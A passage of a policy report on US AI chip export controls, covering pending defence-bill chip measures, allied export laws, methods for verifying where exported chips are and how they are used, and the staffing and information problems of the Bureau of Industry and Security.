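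The arrangement may never be tested in court, because the companies best placed to sue are the ones that wanted the licences, and they have good reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant them. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees and let BIS charge for the cost of processing, but it could not make the arrangement fully lawful, because the constitutional ban on taxing exports binds Congress as well.

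### The 2027 defence bill

ECRA gives presidents wide discretion to loosen or tighten export controls, and the H20 and H200 decisions included both. Three bills now in the annual defence bill would limit that discretion: the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales; the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after export.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, days after Trump's H200 announcement. The bill borrowed from the law on arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the administration would have to notify Congress when chips at least as capable as the H20 were sold to adversaries. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that an early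 version would also have cancelled existing licences and refused new ones until the administration produced a national security strategy. Lawfare, a website on national security law, described the bill as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over control of export policy.

According to Faisal, the version that lawmakers agreed on in December 2026 would ban sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, which would give the November rule firmer support than BIS's reading of "transfer".

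The fixed ban matters more than the 30-day review. BIS can now raise its TPP limit above the B200's 36,000 by issuing a new rule, but it couldn't override a statutory ban that way. The review is weaker than a true congressional veto because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing legislation, which the president can veto. If the chip review follows the arms sales model, opponents will need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a licence the president wants to grant, which they have never achieved for an arms sale. The 30 days would still force the administration to defend a sale before the chips left, which it doesn't have to do now.

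The three chip bills are close to passing as part of the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on 16 June 2026, the House passed its own on 22 July, and negotiators released a joint text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The joint text includes all three chip measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, and Congress was expected to pass it within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) mentions the risk that leaders will tie the bill to a stopgap budget and draw it into a dispute over government funding.

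Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach unrelated measures to it, but any particular measure can still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar proposal called the Gain AI Act. This time Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the measures needed, endorsed them on 3 December.

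### What allied law permits

American law applies to foreign companies through their dependence on American technology. An allied government can control exports directly because the factory, the exporter and the customs post are on its territory. Each of the main allies in the chip supply chain has a law that allows this, though most of these laws developed in response to weapons proliferation rather than economic or technological rivalry.

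| Place | Main law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Dual-use regulation of 2021 | A common list of goods that need a licence; checks on unlisted goods for weapons or certain military uses | Member states issue the licences |
| Netherlands | National rules under the same regulation | Licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security | Covers exports from the Netherlands |
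| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Licences for listed goods and technology to protect international peace and security | Little reach once goods are abroad |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Permits for "strategic items"; separate approval for some core industrial technology | List draws mainly on international agreements |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Permits for "strategic high-tech commodities"; a list of restricted buyers | Little reach once goods are abroad |

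For decades these governments copied most of the entries on their export control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on which civilian goods with military uses to control. Taiwan is not a member but follows similar lists. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the group has struggled to add anything important since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments that want to control a new kind of chipmaking machine now have to do so under national law and coordinate informally.

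Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state require a licence for goods that are not on the common list if public security is at stake. The Netherlands used this power in September 2023 for advanced deposition machines and some of ASML's lithography machines. Article 10 lets member states apply one another's national lists to their own exports, but doesn't oblige them to. A supplier in Germany could therefore face different rules from ASML for related equipment. The European Commission can propose a common position and update the common list, but it cannot issue or refuse a licence.

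Japan made a similar change in July 2023, when it added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list. Exporters need an individual licence for most destinations, apart from 42 friendly countries and regions. The order did not name China, which let the government present it as a general security measure. Taiwan can restrict specific companies by name. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them with controlled goods.

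None of these governments has a general equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Dutch officials can refuse to let a machine be exported to Shanghai, and can require a promise about its use as a condition of the licence. If the buyer takes it to Malaysia and later sends it on, they have little legal power over the re-export. These governments have also not settled whether renting out a chip is an export. The EU definition of an export covers sending software or technology electronically, so a European regulator would face the same argument about processing time that BIS avoided in November.

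The EU has given itself more power over AI models than the United States has. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of the largest models, test those models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious risk. These powers apply to what reaches the European market, so a company could keep training such a model, in Europe or elsewhere, as long as it didn't offer it in the EU.

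### Why equipment controls need allies

Controls on AI chips can work for a while under American law alone because American companies design most of the chips, but controls on chipmaking machines can't. If the US government stops Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying a Chinese factory, the factory can buy machines for many of the same steps from Tokyo Electron. It would have bought its lithography machines from non-American companies anyway. The US restrictions of October 2022 therefore left a gap of nine months before the Japanese rules took effect and eleven months before the Dutch rules did.

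Dutch controls on EUV machines show how much one ally's decision can achieve. After American lobbying, the Netherlands let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China expire in 2019, and it has not approved a sale there since. Dutch officials needed no new legislation because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list.

Washington applied more pressure over older machines. The US normally controls a foreign-made product sold to China only if American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. In October 2023 BIS cut that threshold to zero for certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had its own control on them. ASML's 1970i and 1980i models contain American parts, so the company needed US permission to ship them to those factories. The exemption gave the Dutch government a reason to adopt its own control,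 and in September 2024 it began requiring Dutch licences for both models. ASML could then apply to its own government instead of Washington.

The Match Act would apply the same method more widely. It would restrict both the sale and the servicing of advanced equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls, according to Faisal. These machines need constant maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so a government that controls servicing has some influence over machines it allowed to be exported years ago. An earlier draft banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the bill to require American permission instead.

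ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue to come from China this year, and a Dutch court could again find, as in *Sensor Nederland*, that an American law doesn't excuse a Dutch company from its contracts. The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the Commission can add other foreign laws to it. Neither has happened over chips, and the Dutch government has so far preferred to adopt its own controls. But 150 days is short for a government that has to consult parliament, industry and other EU members. A partner that misses the deadline would have to choose between accepting American licences for its own companies and telling them not to comply. China would encourage the second choice, and in July it was already denouncing the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip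 curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

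## Finding out where chips are and who uses them

Once a chip has left the exporter, its owner can resell it, move it or rent it out, so an export licence means little unless someone can check what happens to the chip afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) splits this checking into three questions: where a chip is, who has it, and what they use it for.

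Checking only one of these can miss a violation. At the Singapore data centre in the earlier example, a location check would find all 4,000 H100s in place, and a check on the buyer would find nothing wrong. Only someone who looked at the rental records would learn that a Shenzhen company was using 1,000 of the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that they think could be running in about a year.

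| Question | Method | In use already? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Tracing export documents | Something similar is | Low | Low |
| Where is it? | Site visits | Yes | High | High |
| Where is it? | Fixed video cameras | Something similar is | Medium | Moderate, during set-up |
| Where is it? | Video tours directed by an auditor | Something similar is | Medium | Moderate |
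| Where is it? | Random return requests | No | High | Moderate |
| Where is it? | Timing a signal from the chip | No | High | Low |
| Who has it? | Enhanced customer checks | Yes | Medium | Low |
| Who has it? | Audits of those checks | Something similar is | Medium | Low |
| What is it used for? | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Something similar is | Low | Low |
| What is it used for? | Audits of the computing that cloud companies supply | No | Medium | Moderate |

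"High" means that even a state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer could get past a "medium" method, and one with moderate resources could defeat a "low" one alone. The paper's ratings are judgements, not test results, so the "high" ratings for random returns and signal timing are predictions. But location is plausibly the easiest of the three questions to answer, because an inspector can go and look at a chip, whereas its use can change within seconds and may leave traces only in a cloud company's records.

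### A register of chips

An inspector at a data centre needs to know how many chips should be there and which ones. Most methods for checking location therefore depend on a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and site. Officials would use it to select serial numbers for a random recall, and to compare a chip's measured location with the one on record. Customer checks can work without a register, although it would help officials notice a customer whose purchases seem inconsistent.

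The United States has only a partial record of where chips are and who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives licence applications and export filings that list quantities and buyers. These show what a company has received over the years, not what is in its building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but data centres that BIS approves in advance must keep them and report twice a year. BIS could extend this requirement to other owners.

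Resale makes a register hard to keep current. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. A few large distributors also supply a scattered network of small resellers around the world. A register that covered only the first sale would miss later resales, when chips are easier to divert. To track those resales, officials would need reports from foreign resellers and help from foreign governments, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would help. Even with an incomplete register, though, investigators could question the last recorded owner of a missing chip.

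A register covers only what people declare. That limitation mattered in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because its inspections concentrated on individual facilities. The agency then began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Chip regulators could similarly compare the register with factory output, since so few factories make advanced chips. The comparison could show that the register was missing 50,000 chips, for example, but not where they were.

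### Documents, visits and cameras

The cheapest way to check where chips have gone is to audit the paperwork. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each through its licence, invoice, shipping record and warehouse receipt. Software can do much of the reading. But companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership, and the records often stop when a chip is resold. Under US rules, a manufacturer isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless the manufacturer knew what the reseller planned. A foreign reseller is liable, but an American auditor can't simply demand to see its books. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are best for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to banned buyers.

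On a site visit, inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, examine the owner's inventory system and photograph what they find. Visits take a lot of staff time, and the owner has to admit outsiders to secure rooms. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found something odd. Inspectors can still be fooled, as American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 case against three men connected with Super Micro. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its built-in secret key.

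Cameras cost less than visits. Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously, as the IAEA's cameras watch nuclear material from tamper-evident housings. United Nations inspectors also put remote-controlled cameras on missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, a staff member can carry one through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack. Both methods are less reliable than a visit because someone who isn't in the room is easier to mislead.

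### Recalling chips at random

Officials could have some chips sent to them instead of travelling to inspect them. They would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline is short so that a chip already taken to another country is unlikely to arrive in time. A missed deadline would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

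Recalling a small random sample of chips can be enough to detect smuggling. If smugglers have diverted 5 percent of the chips, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is still where it should be is 0.95. The chance that all 59 chips in a sample are is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent, so a recall of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 59 is enough for ten thousand chips or ten million. Detecting a smaller share of diverted chips takes a larger sample. For the same 95 percent chance, officials would need to recall 299 chips if smugglers had diverted 1 percent, and almost 3,000 if they had diverted 0.1 percent.

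If all 59 chips came back, officials could be fairly confident that smugglers had taken less than 5 percent. In a fleet of a million H100s, nearly 50,000 could still be missing, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months at 40 percent of rated speed. A worldwide ban would need a much larger sample.

Honest owners will also miss deadlines. If 2 percent of them do, a recall of 59 chips from the fleet with 5 percent diverted would find about three diverted chips and raise one false alarm. Officials could manage that, but the share of false alarms grows as smuggling becomes rarer. With 0.1 percent diverted, a recall of 3,000 chips would again find about three diverted chips, but with 60 false alarms.

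Removing a chip from a working server is a nuisance, but data centres already do it. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. A recall programme would add little to this work, and BIS could lend owners a spare chip while theirs was away. Newer systems pack chips more tightly into liquid-cooled racks, so removing one may be more disruptive than the study suggests. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the first recalls to a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

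### Timing a signal

A chip connected to a network can help show where it is without anyone touching it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can travel at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably closer, because cables don't run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

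Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach a Singapore server. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out mainland China, though the chip could be in Malaysia or western Indonesia instead of Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds could be up to 4,000 kilometres away or in the next building on a congested network.

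Every extra millisecond in a chip's reply adds 100 kilometres to its possible distance from the server, so checking chips near a border requires nearby servers and fast connections. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, and a server there would need a reply in under two milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border. This is why Avellar and Grunewald want dense networks of servers around high-risk countries.

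The method is cheap. The firmware, the low-level software that would run on the chip, is estimated to cost less than $1 million, and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about the price of 500 H100 chips.

But timing works only once a chip is running on a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. Anonymous sources told Reuters in 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some high-risk shipments of AI servers. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Timing also doesn't work in a data centre with no outside connection, which needs inspections instead. And a missing response doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, because its owner may have switched it off or put it in storage.

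Researchers have made a basic version of location verification work on H100s, and Nvidia now has a product called Fleet Intelligence that estimates a chip's location from communication delays and data about the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Google may have done something similar for longer. Two sources said its parent company tracked its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

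Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, probably less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's requirement also leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that a chipmaker can locate chips when customers cooperate, but weaker evidence that it can find chips whose holders want to hide them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

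A capable smuggler could deceive any of these location checks, including signal timing, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend using several together to make evasion slower and more expensive. Signal timing could run continuously, with occasional video checks and a site visit when something looks wrong. If three checks each caught half of all violations and failed independently, together they would catch seven out of eight. But checks that rely on the same paperwork will often fail together, so adding signal timing to a customer check helps more than adding a document check.

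### Checking the customer

Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and accounts. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald also want them to identify the buyer's directors, the people and companies that ultimately own it, the site where the chips will go and the intended use. Exporters would screen all the names against the government's lists of restricted parties. Software that searches corporate records can do much of this, but its results are only as good as its data, and ownership records in some countries are poor.

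These checks are the natural way to apply the headquarters control described earlier, because they can connect a Singapore subsidiary to its parent in Shenzhen. But they happen before the sale, so they can't show that the buyer was itself sold six months later or took on a new tenant.

The seller also has a reason not to check customers too closely. An independent auditor could review whether exporters had done the checks properly, and BIS could compare their reports with shipment records to find large customers missing from the reports. Independent audits would require a system for accrediting auditors, which BIS doesn't have. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, BIS would have to be willing to withdraw accreditation from lenient ones.

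### Telling what chips are doing

An auditor can compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business. For example, the auditor should question a small biology laboratory that rents an unusual amount of computing power. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "low" because a front company can choose a business that fits its purchases. The method also does little about projects that need only modest computing power, which include some of the most dangerous, such as work on biological weapons.

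Cloud companies' records are more informative because they list how many chips a customer used and for how long. An auditor can use them to estimate the customer's total FLOP in the same way as for a training run. If the Singapore tenant ran 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed for 90 days, it used about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The remote access rule came out after Avellar and Grunewald proposed these audits, and it has made them immediately useful. Its limit of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power available to customers, so an auditor only needs to see how many chips each customer can use. The FLOP calculation would matter for a training threshold.

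Cloud companies would have to pool their usage figures to catch customers who split their rentals between providers, much as banks share information to detect fraud. Ansari describes a proposal that would protect customers' privacy within each company. The company would count a customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a threshold.

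The same total amount of computing could come from one training run or from answering millions of users' questions, and enforcing any ban on training would require telling the two apart. Patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity give some indication of which is happening. Ansari reports that software trained on such patterns has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in clouds whose operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers trying to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers spread training across several cloud companies.

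Even 95 percent accuracy produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large jobs are forbidden training runs and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag 19 of the forbidden runs and 49 of the 980 permitted jobs, so only about two in seven flagged jobs would be violations. Reinforcement learning makes jobs harder to classify because it mixes training with inference.

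Electricity use is a less specific sign of AI training. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A meter can detect that load, but a climate simulation could draw the same amount. No published study reports how often this method would mistake other work for AI training.

Counters inside the chip could in principle provide better evidence of how it is used. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can tamper with them, so they are better suited to monitoring a cooperative cloud company than a suspicious rival state.

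Engineers have proposed sturdier designs. One would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, and each circuit would deduct from a licensed allowance as the chip worked. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design would seal the AI chip in a protective enclosure with a separate processor that monitors everything passing in or out. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

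Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, governments could begin relying on it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find evidence of tampering. The IAEA uses this standard, which is more realistic for a device that will spend years in a rival's building.

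### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, now part of the annual defence bill, would require some of these checks for advanced chips sent abroad. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026.

Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism need not be hardware, since the Secretary could choose inspections of the buyer's site, company statements or signals from the chips. Companies would have to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they found evidence of tampering. The Secretary would also study stronger mechanisms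 for later use.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill. The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Task | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
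| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Finish the study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms if appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

On the later timetable, a law passed in December 2026 might not lead to stronger mechanisms until December 2030. The first deadline also moves from 180 days to a year. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, there will be about 60 percent more of it at the later deadline than at the earlier one. But the Secretary can act sooner, and the basic options don't need a year of research.

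Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The Commerce Department could fix it when it writes the rule, since periodic inspections can still be unannounced. Rehman's other objection is that the bill lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. That may matter more, because without such a record an inspector arriving unannounced would not know which chips to look for.

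The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

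Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody has confirmed the conversation, but there is other evidence that tracking is feasible. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the necessary technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own tracking tool. The association is right that nobody has tested such tracking across millions of chips or against determined smugglers. But this is a weak argument against this bill, which requires only "feasible and appropriate" techniques and allows inspections instead.

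Nvidia also objects on security grounds. In August 2025 it wrote that back doors and kill switches in chips would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The Chinese government had summoned the company a week earlier over American proposals for tracking. A chip can report its location without a kill switch, and the bill doesn't require one. But the concern has some basis, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, which a system would verify before the chip could connect.

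## The agency that enforces the rules

Registers, inspections and customer checks all need an agency to run them. The agency needs enough people, technical knowledge of the goods it controls, and information systems that let staff find what their colleagues already know. It also needs independence, so that neither the companies it regulates nor the officials negotiating trade deals can decide which violations it pursues. In the United States this agency is BIS. Besides AI chips, it controls some firearms and satellite parts, and since 2022 it has had to enforce broad restrictions on trade with Russia.

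### People and money

The number of funded posts at BIS rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of the 182 new posts, 104 went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign adversaries and now works mainly on Chinese and Russian components in cars. Enforcement grew from 171 posts to 247. Rule-writing and licence review had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the number of applications processed had risen from 24,782 to 37,943 by 2023, or from about 114 per post to 174.

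At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of these posts were vacant, and more people left after the change of administration. In 2025 MarineLink carried a report that BIS had pushed out experts and lost other staff through buyouts and resignations. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* later reported staff turnover of nearly 20 percent and a drop of about 25 percent in licences processed.

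In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wrote that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Warren suspected that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was holding applications back to review them personally. Kessler thinks earlier officials approved licences too easily, even for sensitive technology, so some of the slowdown may be deliberate. But applications get no extra scrutiny while they sit in a queue, and companies with harmless orders are delayed too.

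The administration has asked for much more money two years running.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Result in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | House bill: $450 million; Senate committee bill: $414.2 million |

The 2026 request, which Axios reported, was for a 59 percent increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee offered only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and BIS finally received about two-fifths of the increase it wanted. Congress has been more generous with the 2027 request. The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice,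 Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which summarizes one of five bills that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November.

Neither bill is law yet. The fiscal year began in October under a stopgap budget that runs to 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps normally hold agencies near the previous year's spending, so BIS cannot count on the new posts until Congress passes a full-year budget.

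The 2027 request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669. The 370 posts added in one year would be nearly five times as many as the unit gained between 2013 and 2024. BIS would have to recruit and train people to fill them while replacing staff who had left.

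BIS has no long-term workforce plan. GAO found that BIS last planned its whole workforce in 2016, to guide budgets through 2022, and stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after 2017. When GAO asked how BIS had calculated its more recent staffing needs, BIS described a model but did not supply it. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation that BIS write a long-term plan. In December 2025, however, it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further to that recommendation or to the other three in the report. All four remain open.

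### How many data centres could officers visit?

Part of the 2027 money would raise the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Suppose each official works 220 days a year and spends half of them on data centres and the other half on other goods and dealings with the host government. Suppose too that each data centre visit takes two officials five days each, including preparation, travel and the report. Then 65 officials could make 65 × 220 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 715 visits a year, and 25 officials could make 275.

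BIS's past record gives a higher but less realistic estimate. BIS made 1,509 end-use checks of all kinds in 2023, and Axios reported that it had 12 export control officers overseas in 2025. If 12 officers had done all of those checks, each would have done about 126 a year. At that rate, 65 officers spending half their time on data centres could visit about 4,100 a year. But other staff probably did some of the checks, and looking at one machine in a distributor's warehouse is much quicker than matching serial numbers in a building with thousands of chips.

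Whether 715 visits is enough depends on how many sites there are. By the earlier estimates, about 4.5 million H100-equivalents were outside both the United States and China at the end of 2025. Nobody has published a full list of where they are, so the table uses two possible average site sizes.

| Officers abroad | Visits per year | Time to visit 900 sites of 5,000 chips | Time to visit 4,500 sites of 1,000 chips |
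|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 275 | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| 65 | 715 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |

The world's stock of chips has more than doubled since then, so the real times would be longer unless the new chips went mostly into existing sites. An inspector who arrives after six years will find chips that are nearly obsolete. The larger force could still be useful if it concentrated on a few risky countries and on sites where a simpler check had raised doubts. It could not routinely inspect every site, and a treaty that required this would need a much bigger inspectorate.

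### Dummy servers

A visit also achieves little if the inspector can't tell a working server from a fake. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. Kessler, whose agents helped obtain the indictment, described a "multi-billion dollar scheme" to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

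According to the charges, as summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, the servers had already gone to China when inspectors came looking for them. The defendants allegedly showed the inspectors non-working replicas, repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

If the charges are true, an inspector who compared serial numbers with a list would have found everything in order. Someone with engineering training and permission to switch the machines on would have had a much better chance of detecting the fraud. The licensing system also relies on exporters to vet their customers, but the alleged fraud involved the exporter's own staff. In a March 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that such supply chain failures in Southeast Asia made Nvidia's assurances about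 direct sales to China very hard to believe. They reminded the Commerce Department that Nvidia can't delegate its duty to check customers.

BIS has asked for $11.7 million in its 2027 budget for 38 specialised engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 per post. They would assess whether goods needed a licence and give evidence in criminal trials. The posts are sensible because prosecutors have to prove that a chip exceeded the limits, and jurors may never have heard of total processing performance (TPP). But most of this work happens in offices and courtrooms, and the officers abroad need similar skills or a way to bring an engineer along.

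### Information that staff can't find

BIS reviews licence applications with the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and the four keep relevant information in several places. GAO describes an unclassified system where BIS processes applications, a classified Defense Department system where the other departments view them, a classified website for supporting documents, and classified email.

The gaps between these systems affect licensing decisions. BIS writes reports on how risky particular foreign buyers are and puts them on the classified website, which only a few people in other departments can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know such a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a formal dispute, in which everyone must share what they have. If a BIS analyst had reported that a Malaysian buyer shares an address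 with a Chinese military supplier, an Energy Department reviewer could approve the sale without seeing the warning. A reviewer could also hold up a harmless sale to find out whether a warning exists.

BIS has also removed conditions from licences after the departments had agreed on them, and Defense officials identified seven such licences. BIS replied that some of the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or concerned goods that nobody had asked to export, and that it eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven licences. BIS may have been right about the individual conditions, but officials in the other departments learned of the changes only by chance, when they looked up old licences as precedents. The policy on H200 sales to China depends heavily on conditions, such as the buyer's safeguards on remote access, so if BIS removed one without the other departments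 noticing, the reason for approving a sale might no longer hold.

Some of this would be cheap to fix. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernising its technology, about 1.5 percent of what Congress gave it for 2026. It told GAO that a portal for classified information, open to every reviewer, would help. But the Defense Department would also need to change its own system, and more money for BIS would not guarantee that.

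### The Megaspeed inquiry

The handling of one investigation has raised sharper questions about independence. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, spent $4.8 billion or more on Nvidia-based equipment from June 2024 to February 2026, according to shipping and customs data cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). That is about twenty times BIS's budget for 2026. Investigators wanted to know whether any of the equipment had reached China.

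The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on 16 November:

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- May 2025: Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company's site and interview its chief executive.
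- Afterwards: the Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

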